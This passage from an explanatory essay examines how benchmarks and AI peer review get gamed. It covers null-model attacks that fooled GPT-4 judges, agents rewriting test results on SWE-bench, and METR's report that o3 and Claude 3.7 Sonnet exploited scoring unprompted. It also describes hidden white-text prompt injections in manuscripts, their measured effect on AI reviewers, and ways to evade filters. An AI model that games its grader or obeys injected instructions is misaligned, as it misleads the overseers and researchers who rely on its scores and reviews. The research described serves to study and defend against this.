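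LMArena released more than 2,000 of the battles. They show long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Adjusting for style moved the entry only from second to fifth. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the version Meta had released came 32nd when LMArena tested it. A fall of 30 places is far too large to be due to chance, and the style adjustment seems not to have accounted for most of what voters had liked.

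There was also a rumour that Meta had trained Llama 4 on questions from standard tests. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran Meta's generative AI work, called this "simply not true", according to ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder reports. Under Arena's current policy, if a developer releases a different model from the early version Arena scored, Arena removes the entry until it has tested the released model.

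### The same answer to every question

Human votes take weeks to collect, so developers also used benchmarks graded by AI judges. One of these, AlpacaEval 2.0, used GPT-4 to compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a reference model. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues submitted a "null model", a program that gives the same answer to every prompt.

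Answers containing only self-praise won less than 1% of the time. The team then wrote an answer that imitated the layout of the judge's instructions. This answer appeared to end the real comparison, included an instruction to ignore that comparison, and supplied a new one in which the task was to output nothing and both answers were blank. Because the two blank answers were identical, the judge tended to pick the first, and the team had arranged the labels so that this counted as a win for the null model.

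This approach won 76.8% of comparisons after AlpacaEval's adjustment for length. Adding an automatically optimised string of gibberish raised the figure to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model. The same method scored 9.55 out of 10 on another benchmark, MT-Bench. The AlpacaEval judge processed all 805 answers without detecting the problem, which a person would have noticed after reading one.

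That record is now mainly of historical interest, because developers have turned to benchmarks that give an AI agent a practical task, such as repairing software or using a website. A program usually checks the result, so there is often no judge to persuade. But the agent may be able to tamper with the checking program or find the answers.

### Agents that can change their own marks

In SWE-bench Verified, an agent tries to fix real software faults, and the benchmark then runs tests on the code in the same workspace the agent has been editing. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that an agent could change every result to a pass by adding a nine-line file that the testing software loads automatically.

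BenchJack is an AI tool that searches a benchmark for flaws and writes a program to exploit them. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine without solving any tasks. On WebArena, which tests web browsing, it found leaked answers.

An audit of this kind shows what an agent could do and doesn't measure how many published scores are false, but there are real cases. The makers of IQuest-Coder-V1 reported 81.4% on SWE-bench, but the model had got about a quarter of its correct answers by looking up the official fixes in the software's change history. The evaluation group METR found that two 2025 models, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, exploited the scoring in more than 30% of runs without being told to. The developer benefits from the higher score even if it didn't intend the cheating.

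Fixing individual flaws often didn't help for long. After one round of repairs, almost all of BenchJack's original exploits failed, but a second run found new ones. That round cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. Three rounds brought those four below 10%, and WebArena and OSWorld, a test of desktop computing, to zero. Others, including SWE-bench Verified, remained easy to exploit because of basic design choices, such as running the agent and the grader in the same place. OpenAI also found that over half of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it audited had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, and it has stopped using the benchmark to evaluate new models.

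*OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark published in November, checks what agents did as well as their scores. AI reviewers read every run, and people check each suspected exploit against the commands the agent gave. Failed attempts count too. *OWE-Bench* publishes the exploits alongside the scores and lists 11 borderline cases separately. These checks depend on the AI reviewers noticing the exploit, and Wang and colleagues cite several studies in which automatic detectors proved unreliable.

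### Private questions and outside checks

Keeping test questions private makes it harder for a developer to train on the answers. It wouldn't have stopped a file that rewrites test results, or the null model, which Zheng and colleagues designed without using the benchmark's questions. Questions are also hard to keep private. If a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives every question and could save them for next time. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on evaluators, such as the company Scale AI, that hide some or all of their methods. Outsiders can't check hidden questions, so they must trust the evaluator to have written them well and marked the answers correctly.

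Independent testing helps when developers are selective about what they submit and report. Arena exposed the gap between Meta's two models by testing the one that people could download. But an outside tester that runs a flawed benchmark will get the same inflated score as the developer.

Testers may also depend financially on the companies they test. Like a credit rating agency, Arena now earns money from companies whose products it ranks. It sells evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, and its revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June 2026. In October investors valued it at $3.1 billion, IT之家 reports. Arena said at the time that fixed benchmarks fail once a model detects that it is being tested, and that the world needs a neutral judge. Outsiders can check Arena's method because it publishes its ranking code, but it releases only a fraction of its data, too little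 to recompute the whole leaderboard.

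## Papers written to sway AI peer reviewers

Before accepting a paper, a conference or journal asks several researchers in the field to review it. Many reviewers now have a language model do part of this work, so authors have a reason to write for the model as well as the reviewer.

The largest official trial of AI peer review took place at AAAI-26, an AI conference. Biswas, Wagstaff and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that each of the 22,977 papers sent for full review received one clearly labelled AI review as well as the human ones. AAAI, the association behind the conference, did not let the AI give numerical ratings, and people made all the decisions. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) report in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that survey participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, but thought the AI more likely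 to dwell on minor issues and make technical errors.

Unofficial use is widespread. The detection company Pangram classified 21% of the 75,800 reviews at another AI conference, ICLR 2026, as entirely AI-generated and 43% as entirely human. These figures don't show how many reviewers broke the rules, because ICLR allowed AI use if reviewers disclosed it, and detectors make mistakes. The computer vision conference CVPR, by contrast, banned AI-written reviews in 2026. A 2024 study found that 46% of the top 100 medical journals prohibited AI in peer review, while 32% allowed limited use.

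### Hidden instructions in manuscripts

In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that authors had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in papers on arXiv, a site where scientists post work before publication. People couldn't see the instructions because the text was white or extremely small, but software that extracts text from PDFs passes it to the model. This method is called prompt injection, and some websites also use it on AI search tools. According to Smithsonian magazine, the lead authors came from 14 institutions, including Peking University and Columbia University, in eight countries.

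Lin (2026), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for phrases used in hidden prompts and found 18 papers that contained them. Ten demanded a positive review, three told the model to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three gave the model an outline for its review, with four strengths to praise and a few trivial weaknesses to mention. Many of the instructions were nearly identical, which suggests that authors copied them from one another. Eighteen is a minimum, because an author could add the text to the version submitted for review and delete it before posting the paper publicly.

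One author called the practice inappropriate and planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended it as a trap for "lazy reviewers" who use AI against the rules. Lin replies that a real trap would ask for something useless to the author, such as a review of a different paper. An instruction to praise the paper is a poor trap because the review it produces looks like any other favourable one. Collu, Salviati and colleagues point out in *Publish to Perish* (2025) that hidden text can have honest uses, such as making the model refuse to write a review or leave a recognisable mark in it. None of the 18 papers used hidden text in either of these ways.

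Lin found no hidden instructions in published, peer-reviewed papers in 2025. In November 2026, Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reported one in a paper in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted the paper for breaching its editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) reports that the authors confirmed adding the instruction to a revised version, in white one-point type in the data availability statement.

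Retraction Watch also described a preprint with an instruction inside a figure, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph. Nick Brown, who investigates suspect papers, had found it. The instruction was to give "a balanced but ultimately good review", which would arouse less suspicion than pure praise. The journal version doesn't contain the text, as one would expect if authors remove such instructions before publication. Neither case shows that the instruction changed a review.

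### How far hidden instructions move a score

Some of the instructions found in 2025 may have had little effect. Collu and colleagues inserted one of these instructions into two rejected papers and asked GPT-4o for five reviews of each. The average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other, and the model still listed weaknesses. But GPT-4o already rated both papers so highly that the ratings had little room to rise.

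Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Give a Positive Review Only*, ran a larger test on 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. They put one of four instructions from real manuscripts in white text on the last page and had each model review every paper three times. In an iterated version of the attack, a model read the review, rewrote the instruction to get a higher rating and tried again, for up to three rounds. These are the average ratings out of ten:

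| AI reviewer | No hidden text | "Positive review only" | "Recommend accepting" | Both | Outline for the review | Iterated, starting from "both" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 7.1 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 9.9 | 8.5 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.0 | 6.9 | 7.1 | 8.9 | 7.7 | 9.8 |
| GPT-5 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 5.9 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

GPT-5 resisted instructions that began by telling it to ignore its earlier ones, probably because its training had covered such obvious attacks. The outline worked better because it looked like a conference's guidelines for reviewers. The last column uses the best rating from any round, so luck inflates the figures somewhat, which matters most for GPT-5 because its gain was smaller.

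Authors usually don't know which model a reviewer will use. Instructions that GPT-5 had refined raised all three models' ratings by more than two points, whereas DeepSeek's blunt commands raised GPT-5's ratings by only 0.15 points. Tomorrow's Publisher describes a study in *JAMA Network Open* that simulated reviews of medical papers. In some conditions, hidden instructions raised the share of recommendations to accept from zero to nearly 100%, and the models identified fewer scientific flaws.

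### Rewording the abstract

An author can also raise an AI reviewer's score without hiding anything. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, changed only the abstract, about 3.5% of a typical conference paper. They used 80 rejected conference papers, half of them written by AI, and 20 published articles from *Nature Communications*. Their program works like this:

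1. A language model writes four new versions of the abstract.
2. An AI reviewer reviews the paper six times with each version.
3. The program keeps the version with the highest average rating, if it beats the current one.
4. It repeats the process for five rounds.

The team tried three kinds of rewriting: preserving the exact meaning, writing a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and exaggerating the paper's importance. They then compared eight reviews of the original with eight of the new version, and counted a success only if the rating rose by a statistically significant amount.

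The attack succeeded for about 38% of the conference papers, counting the best of the three kinds of rewrite for each paper. Three tries at a 5% significance test would produce chance successes for at most 15% of papers, so most of the successes were real. Among successful rewrites, the average gain was 1.31 points out of ten from Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 from GPT 5.4 Mini. The attack succeeded for over 50% of the papers that the AI had clearly rejected. Each attack took about five minutes and cost about $1.

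The rewrites also worked on other models, including the larger GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though less often. The attack was weaker on the *Nature Communications* articles, where it succeeded 20% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash and 5% with GPT 5.4 Mini. Those articles are about twice as long, so the abstract makes up a smaller share of the model's input.

Rewriting more of the paper has a larger effect. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) let a program revise the abstract, introduction, related work and discussion, but not the data, figures, equations or results. Ratings from three AI reviewers rose by an average of 1.21 points, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point. This success rate isn't directly comparable with the 38%, which required statistical significance. Changing how the paper compared itself with earlier work, or adding analysis to the discussion,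 helped more than polishing sentences. Emphasising strengths worked reliably, but explaining away weaknesses often backfired. In the test by Baumann and colleagues, even a single rewrite of the whole paper, with no repeated search, raised AI scores by 0.45 points.

### Why rewording is harder to ban

Hidden white text in a manuscript is easy to prohibit because honest authors don't need it. Among leading AI conferences, CVPR and ICLR treat hidden instructions to AI reviewers as collusion, and ICML rejects papers that contain them. South Korean guidelines also ban them, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026).

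A reworded abstract contains nothing unusual, and the conference never sees the 20 versions that scored lower. Many conferences let authors use AI to improve their writing, which especially helps people writing in a second language. A rule against rewriting to raise an AI reviewer's score would have to distinguish authors who did that from authors who used the same tool for clarity and submitted similar text.

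Their motives don't settle which of them is gaming the review. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey of 230 publications and records, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) caution that a higher score for the same scientific content shows that the reviewer is sensitive to presentation, but isn't enough by itself to tell manipulation from clearer writing. Clearer writing may help a reviewer understand a paper better and rightly give it a higher score.

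In the study by Li and colleagues, the rewrites raised the scores for soundness and contribution more than the score for presentation, though the experiments hadn't changed. If the rewrites had only made the papers clearer, the presentation score should have risen most. A standard measure of fluency didn't improve either. A clearer abstract might still help a reviewer see that a method is sound, but this is unlikely to explain most of the gain, since the reviewer had the full paper in both cases. Exaggerating the paper's importance is the clearest case of gaming. To test the other changes, researchers could show both versions to human experts and see whether their scores rise too.

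### Checks on the text and the reviewer

A conference can catch most hidden text by comparing the text extracted from a paper's PDF with the words a program recognises in images of its pages. Words that appear only in the extracted text are invisible to people. The conference could also give the AI reviewer only the page images, which would block white text completely.

Searching for suspicious phrases is less reliable. Collu and colleagues evaded such searches by splitting keywords or replacing letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones, and the models still followed the instructions.

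Zhou and colleagues asked DeepSeek-Chat to look for hidden instructions before scoring a paper. It detected 99% of them, and the average rating fell from 10.0 to 7.3, close to the original 7.1. But 25 of the 100 papers still scored more than 1.5 points too high, and 17 scored more than 1.5 points too low, possibly because the model penalised them for the instructions. Having one model remove the instructions and another score the cleaned paper worked better. This detected 97% of the attacks, left three papers with inflated scores and made none too low. However, when the attackers wrote instructions designed to escape detection, the first version of the defence caught only 24%.

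Dividing the reviewing between models may also make scores harder to manipulate. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested several AI review systems on papers with manipulative text inserted after the conclusion. One system's scores changed little, possibly because the model that combined its reviews never saw the inserted text.

None of these checks would catch a reworded abstract, because people see the same text that the software processes. AAAI's ban on AI ratings removes the number an author would most like to raise, but a flattering AI review could still influence the people who decide whether to accept the paper.

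### Instructions planted by organisers

In 2026 ICML's organisers used hidden instructions themselves, to catch reviewers who had promised not to use AI. One of the conference's two policies banned AI, and the other let reviewers use it to understand papers and polish reviews. Authors could insist on the ban for their own papers, according to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) say in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that nobody who strongly preferred to use AI had to review under the ban.

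For each paper, the organisers picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF to include both in the review. The chance of picking any particular pair is less than one in ten billion, so a human reviewer would almost never use both by accident. Staff also read every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only mentioning it.

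They found 795 violations, about 1% of all reviews, by 506 reviewers. Many of them were reviewing in return for having their own papers considered, and ICML rejected 497 of those papers, about 2% of all submissions. Lin had described this kind of trap, in which the phrases do nothing for the authors. It caught only careless reviewers, since a reviewer could delete the instruction or edit the phrases out, and the method was public knowledge for most of the review period. Some models also ignored the instruction.

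The NeurIPS conference also planted hidden instructions in papers. A reviewer named Auer told The Transmitter that converting PDFs to Word files had made some of them visible. He rejected one paper because he thought its authors had tried to cheat, but reversed his decision when he found hidden text in a second paper. Other reviewers who made the same mistake may not have realised it. The organisers said they couldn't discuss the method in detail without making it less effective.

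### Are AI reviews better than human ones?

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, make a strong case for AI review. They took 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on drafts before authors submit them to a journal. The 134 human reviews were unusually good, and 88% of the authors surveyed rated theirs as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers. GPT-5.5 and former journal editors compared the reviews without knowing which were human, and the AI reviews won on every criterion. The AI reviews contained no invented sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the rate in the human reviews.

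AI judges tend to favour AI-written text, so King and Worthington also tested human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. The human editors are a further safeguard against this bias. Other comparisons of AI and human reviews have had mixed results. In a study of 119 articles from *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher than human reviews on five of seven criteria.

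These results don't refute the manipulation studies. Authors who used rapidPeer wanted advice on a draft and had nothing to gain by fooling the reviewer, whereas an author submitting to a conference wants a high score. A reviewer can give excellent comments on honest papers and still be easy to mislead. Similarly, the AI judges that accepted near-empty answers had agreed closely with people on ordinary ones. King and Worthington list manipulation among the worries about AI review. The stronger model they used may resist it better than Gemini 3 Flash or GPT 5.4 Mini, but they didn't test this.

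An inflated abstract might also sway human reviewers, but they differ more from one another than AI reviewers do. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between the scores of different AI reviewers, compared with 0.15 between AI and human scores. An abstract that sways one AI reviewer is therefore more likely to sway another.

They also compared how well the two kinds of score predicted ICLR's decisions. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the human scores ranked the accepted one higher about 82% of the time, and the AI scores 71%. The comparison isn't a clean test of quality, because the people making the decisions had read the reviews and could have given more weight to the human ones.

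AI reviews are safest as advice to authors before submission, when they gain nothing by misleading the reviewer. ICML offered such a service in 2026, using a Google tool. But if a conference later used the same model to help choose papers, authors would already have had a chance to practise misleading it.

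## How much a measure still tells once people target it

An author who practises on an AI reviewer is adapting to its scoring rule, and a scorer who expects this can choose the rule accordingly. Economists and computer scientists have modelled that choice mathematically to estimate how informative a score remains after people have gamed it.

### Raising the threshold

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, treat scoring as a game with two moves. The scorer first publishes a rule f that accepts or rejects people according to their features. Each person, whose true features are x, then presents the features x′ that maximise

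f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where f(x′) is what the outcome is worth to that person and c is the cost of changing x into x′. The scorer wants to accept the people who deserved it on their original features. For example, children from homes with many books tend to do well at school. If a school selected pupils on this basis, parents could fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

In the exam example from the opening section, a pass was worth 30 and gaming cost 2 a point, so everyone within 15 points of the pass mark of 70 got in. The scorer can correct for this by raising the pass mark to 85. Applicants whose real level is 70 or more will still pass, gaming if they need to, while those below 70 will fail because gaming their way to 85 would cost more than a pass is worth.

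Hardt and colleagues prove that a scorer can find a nearly optimal threshold of this kind from sample data if it knows the costs and they have a fairly simple form. For general costs, even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) adds that a rule a computer can learn from examples when nobody games it may become impossible to learn when people respond, even if the costs are very simple.

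Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from the Brazilian site Apontador, half of them spam. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little and the researchers had deliberately given it wrong information about how hard it is for spammers to change their reviews. But the researchers calculated how spammers would respond instead of observing them, so the test doesn't show that real spammers behave as the researchers assumed.

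### Who pays for the higher threshold

With the pass mark at 85, an applicant whose real level is 75, who used to pass without gaming, must now spend 20 on it or fail. If levels are evenly spread, half of all qualified applicants now have to game to pass, at an average cost of 15.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average cost to qualified people the "social burden". Here it is 7.5, including people whose cost is zero. They prove that, in models of this type, a scorer can't improve on the accuracy of the original threshold without increasing this burden.

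The burden is also uneven. Suppose gaming costs some applicants 6 a point because they can't afford a good coach. They can add only five points, so they need a real level of 80 to pass, while everyone else needs 70. Milli and colleagues show that raising the threshold widens the gap between two groups if gaming costs one group more, or if that group's qualified members start with lower scores.

The researchers found the second pattern in a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, where black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. The data don't show how hard it is for either group to raise a score, so the researchers had to assume how hard each point is to gain. They recommend that scorers consider a threshold between the original one and the most accurate one. A scorer could also raise the threshold gradually, since people need time to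 learn how to game a new rule.

### When people differ in how well they game

The higher pass mark selects the right people only if everyone faces the same costs. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, model people who differ both in quality and in how easily they can game. In a simple version,

score = quality + m × gaming skill

where m is larger if the score is easier to manipulate or more valuable to have. Gaming skill can include money and willingness to cheat as well as talent. If quality and gaming skill are independent and each has a variance of 1, the variance of the score is 1 + m², and the share of it that comes from quality is

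1 / (1 + m²)

This share is 0.8 when m is 0.5, 0.5 when m is 1, and 0.2 when m is 2. In the last case, gaming accounts for most of the difference between high and low scores.

If everyone had the same gaming skill, gaming would add the same amount to every score and leave the ranking unchanged. If every hotel inflated its rating by half a star, travellers could still find the best one, though the hotels would have wasted their money. A scorer loses information because some people game more than others, so the total amount of gaming is a poor guide to how much information is lost.

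Frankel and Kartik also point out that sharing a score with more users can make it less informative for its original users. If landlords start checking credit scores, for example, people have more reason to inflate theirs, and banks may learn less from the scores about who will repay.

### Why a gameable score deserves less weight

Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) considers how much weight the scorer should give to such a score. Suppose it estimates quality by multiplying the score by a weight w and correcting for the average amount of gaming. People game more when the score counts for more, so the score becomes quality + m × w × gaming skill. The average squared error of the estimate is then

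(1 − w)² + m²w⁴

The first term is the error from making too little use of real differences in quality, and the second is the error from gaming. With m equal to 1, the formula gives:

| How the scorer chooses the weight | Weight | Share of score variance due to quality | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the score | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Relies on data from before anyone gamed | 1 | 50% | 1.00 |
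| Refits the weight to new data until it settles | 0.68 | 68% | 0.32 |
| Allows for gaming in advance | 0.59 | 74% | 0.29 |

A weight of 1 on the score fits past data, because the score used to equal quality. Once people respond to that weight, it predicts quality no better than giving everyone the same estimate. Refitting the weight removes most of the error. A weight of 0.68 is the best fit to the data that people produce in response to it.

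A slightly lower weight is better still, because a small move away from the best fit adds almost no error but reduces gaming straight away. The lower weight is hard to keep to, though. With the weight at 0.59, people game less, and the new data would justify a weight of 0.74. A scorer who keeps refitting the weight to new data ends up back at 0.68. A bank with many competitors may have to do this, because it would otherwise lose business to rivals that make full use of the data.

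This advice depends on how gaming skill relates to quality. Frankel and Kartik suggest that sellers who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products, which fits the evidence from Amazon. If the worst sellers inflate their ratings most, gaming narrows the gap in ratings between good and bad products. When this pattern is strong and gaming is mild, the best weight can be above 1, because the scorer needs to magnify the remaining gap.

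Making a score harder to game can also increase gaming. Gans and Kominers, in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, find that this happens when the score sets a price, such as a wage or an interest rate, and gaming accounts for most of the variation in the score. The market's trust in the score then grows faster than the opportunities to game it shrink. In their model, this never happens when the score allocates a fixed number of places by rank.

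The model also assumes that the scorer doesn't value gaming skill itself, but a college might value the ability to prepare for a test. *Stakes and Signals* compared similar students in Brazil who took the same test either to assess their school or to get into a leading university. The gap between rich and poor students was wider when admission was at stake, as one would expect if wealthier students prepared more. Yet the high-stakes scores better predicted how students did at college, so higher stakes don't always make a score less informative. Preparation may have taught students something useful, or they may have been careless when the result didn't matter to them.

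### Rules that reward real improvement

In the models described so far, every change in a score is gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan model people who can choose between gaming and real effort, and they work out when a scorer can make real effort more attractive than gaming.

In their classroom example, a teacher grades a test and some homework. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each, an hour preparing to cheat adds 3 points to the test, and an hour looking up answers adds 3 points to the homework. If only the test counts, cheating on it raises the grade more than studying does. If the teacher adds the two marks together, an hour of study adds 4 points and an hour of either kind of cheating adds 3. Studying is the best choice whenever the test counts for between a third and two thirds of the grade.

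To match an hour of study, a student would need 80 minutes of cheating, 40 on the test and 40 on the homework. If an hour of study added only 1 point to each, 40 minutes of cheating would be enough, 20 on each. The student could then always save time by cheating instead, so no grading rule that rewards higher marks would make study worthwhile. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this way of checking whether effort can be encouraged works in general. They also show that if any rule of that kind can encourage the desired effort, a simple weighted sum can.

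One proposal is for a review site to combine a restaurant's ratings with its number of visitors, since better food raises both while a fake review raises only the ratings. This works only if there is no easy way to raise both without improving the food. On Amazon, paid reviewers raised sales as well as ratings because they had to buy the product.

### People who misjudge the rule

All these models assume that people know the rule and calculate their best response, but people may misjudge which features matter. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, found support for such biases in user studies. They show that people who misjudge a rule can put too much effort into some features and too little into others. This can leave the scorer better off, for example if applicants underestimate an easily faked feature and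 so fake it less, or worse off if they overestimate it.

*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) adds psychological biases, including people's tendency to misjudge probabilities, to the model of Hardt and colleagues. Without these biases, it reduces to the original model. A scorer could also try to cause mistakes by hiding the rule (discussed in "Whether keeping the criteria secret protects a score").

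### When retraining settles

In practice, scorers usually revise their rules. Spam filters were an early example. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues noted that these filters can quickly lose accuracy as spammers learn to beat them, and that engineers then had to rebuild them by hand. They modelled the contest as a game and designed a filter that anticipates the spammer's best move. In their experiments it greatly outperformed an ordinary filter, but the spammers in their model adapt to the old filter and can't respond to the new one.

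Most scorers wait for people to respond and then refit the rule to the new data, which is also the obvious repair for a default model that has decayed. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when this process comes to rest. It is certain to do so if

ε × β / γ < 1

Here ε is how far the data shift when the rule changes by one unit. β limits how abruptly the slope of the scorer's error can change, and γ is how sharply that error curves upwards around the best rule. Each round of retraining multiplies the rule's distance from the resting point by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold.

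In the example above, when m is 1, refitting moves the weight from 1 to 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and it eventually settles at 0.68. The weight settles whenever m is below 2. When m is 3, it ends up alternating between about 0.87 and 0.13. A high weight leads to so much gaming that the score looks nearly useless in the new data. The scorer then gives it very little weight, people stop gaming it, and the score looks reliable again.

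Perdomo and colleagues simulated the repeated retraining of a credit-scoring rule on the records of 18,357 people, who could alter three of ten features, such as how many credit lines they had open. The rule settled within a few rounds when people responded weakly to it, but not when they responded strongly. Everyone in the simulation altered the features by the same amount, so gaming never changed the order of the applicants. The simulation therefore provides little evidence of how much information gaming destroys.

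Retraining can settle on a bad rule. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the settled rule is close to the best one if the data respond only weakly to the rule and the scorer's error isn't too sensitive to the data. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which retraining settles on the worst rule available. A scorer may not notice, because refitting would give the same rule again. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, finding the best rule is usually much harder than finding a settled one, because the scorer has to learn how people would respond to rules it hasn't tried.

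Later work extends these guarantees. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) states their conditions in terms of a model's predictions instead of its parameters, which makes them usable for neural networks. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) loosens the conditions somewhat.

Another limitation of the basic model, which Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, is that people in it respond to each new rule as if it were the first. But a spammer who has already built a private blog network or a stock of fake accounts can reuse them against the next rule, so gaming may get easier from round to round.

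Repeated scoring can also favour honest effort. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes Harris and colleagues' version of Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, in which improvement carries over to later rounds but gaming doesn't. This lets the scorer encourage a wider range of useful behaviour. In the exam example, a point takes 10 units of effort to learn and 2 to fake. Someone who takes the exam once will fake it, but someone who must retake it every year, and remembers what they learned, will need less effort overall by studying if they expect to take it more than five times.

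## Whether keeping the criteria secret protects a score

Most of the models in the last section assume that people know the scoring rule, but many scorers try to keep it from them. Google doesn't publish its ranking weights. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) scores tax returns to decide which to audit, and keeps both the formula and the scores secret.

The argument for secrecy goes like this:

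1. People can game a rule only if they know what it rewards.
2. Keeping the rule secret stops them from finding out.
3. Honest people lose less from the secrecy than the scorer would lose from gaming.

Tax audits are a good case for secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, cite the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that if the IRS published its audit criteria, people who didn't meet them could cheat without much fear of an audit. Published criteria caused similar trouble before 2008, when banks fitted their securities to the rating agencies' models.

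### What a gamer needs to know

People can game some scores with hardly any knowledge of the criteria. A hotel owner doesn't need to know how a travel site weights its reviews, because another five-star review will help under almost any formula. Other criteria are hard to game even for people who know them. A borrower who learns that a lender looks at the age of credit accounts can't quickly create an old one, although some Americans got around this by paying to be added to a stranger's account.

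Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosing a feature used in scoring does harm only if the feature is loosely tied to the quality that matters, people can change it, and the change leads to a wrong decision. If a lender says that it rewards paying bills on time, and borrowers respond by paying on time, the lender has lost nothing. They conclude that scorers can usually disclose a good deal safely, and that the debate should be about which details to disclose.

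Bambauer and Zarsky take the threat of gaming more seriously. They list secrecy among the ways a scorer can counter it, along with collecting more data, making the model more complex, changing it quickly and using features that people can't easily alter. But they also see a benefit in gaming, which gives people some control over how others judge them. Laws that require disclosure protect that control but may make scores less accurate, and Bambauer and Zarsky don't say whether control or accuracy should come first.

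The risk of gaming depends largely on how precise the disclosure is. Telling borrowers that payment history matters mostly encourages them to pay their bills, but telling someone with a score of 618 that the cutoff is 620 shows them exactly how far they need to inflate it. Scorers also have other reasons to prefer secrecy, such as avoiding criticism and keeping competitors from copying them, so their warnings about gaming deserve some scepticism.

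### Working out a hidden rule

Outsiders can often discover a rule by experiment. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of ten features, and the scorer tells people their exact scores. An outsider can work out all the weights from eleven submissions, one as a baseline and ten that each change a single feature. If the scorer says only "pass" or "fail", someone looking for a pass mark between 0 and 100 can find it to within a point in seven tries by halving the range each time. This gives the IRS a reason to hide the scores as well as the formula.

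Fake identities make such experiments easier. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report about a swindler who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 from the lender in a day and vanished. Honest people can also pool their results. In Germany, a campaign collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer the secret credit score of SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau.

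Rules also get out through leaks and former employees, and a scorer can't easily make them secret again. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper by Björkegren and colleagues, points out that a valuable rule disclosed to a few people can spread to the whole market. A scorer therefore can't safely test disclosure on a small group first.

Secret criteria favour insiders and people who can pay for advice until everyone learns them. Frankel and Kartik showed that a score loses information when some people game it more than others, so criteria known only to some can do more damage than published ones. Even after publication, people with more money or skill can exploit the criteria more effectively.

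### When secrecy hurts the scorer

Secrecy can also backfire when the scorer has already allowed for gaming. In the exam example, the examiner raised the pass mark from 70 to 85, expecting everyone with a real level of 70 or more to make up the difference by gaming. Suppose the examiner hides the new mark and applicants wrongly conclude from their friends' results that it is 84. Qualified applicants whose real level is below 84 game their scores up to exactly 84, and those between 84 and 85 do nothing because they think they are safe. Both groups fail because of this one-point error, and together they make up half of the qualified applicants.

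Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, analyse this problem in general. They define

price of opacity = error when people respond to their estimate of the rule − error when they respond to the real rule

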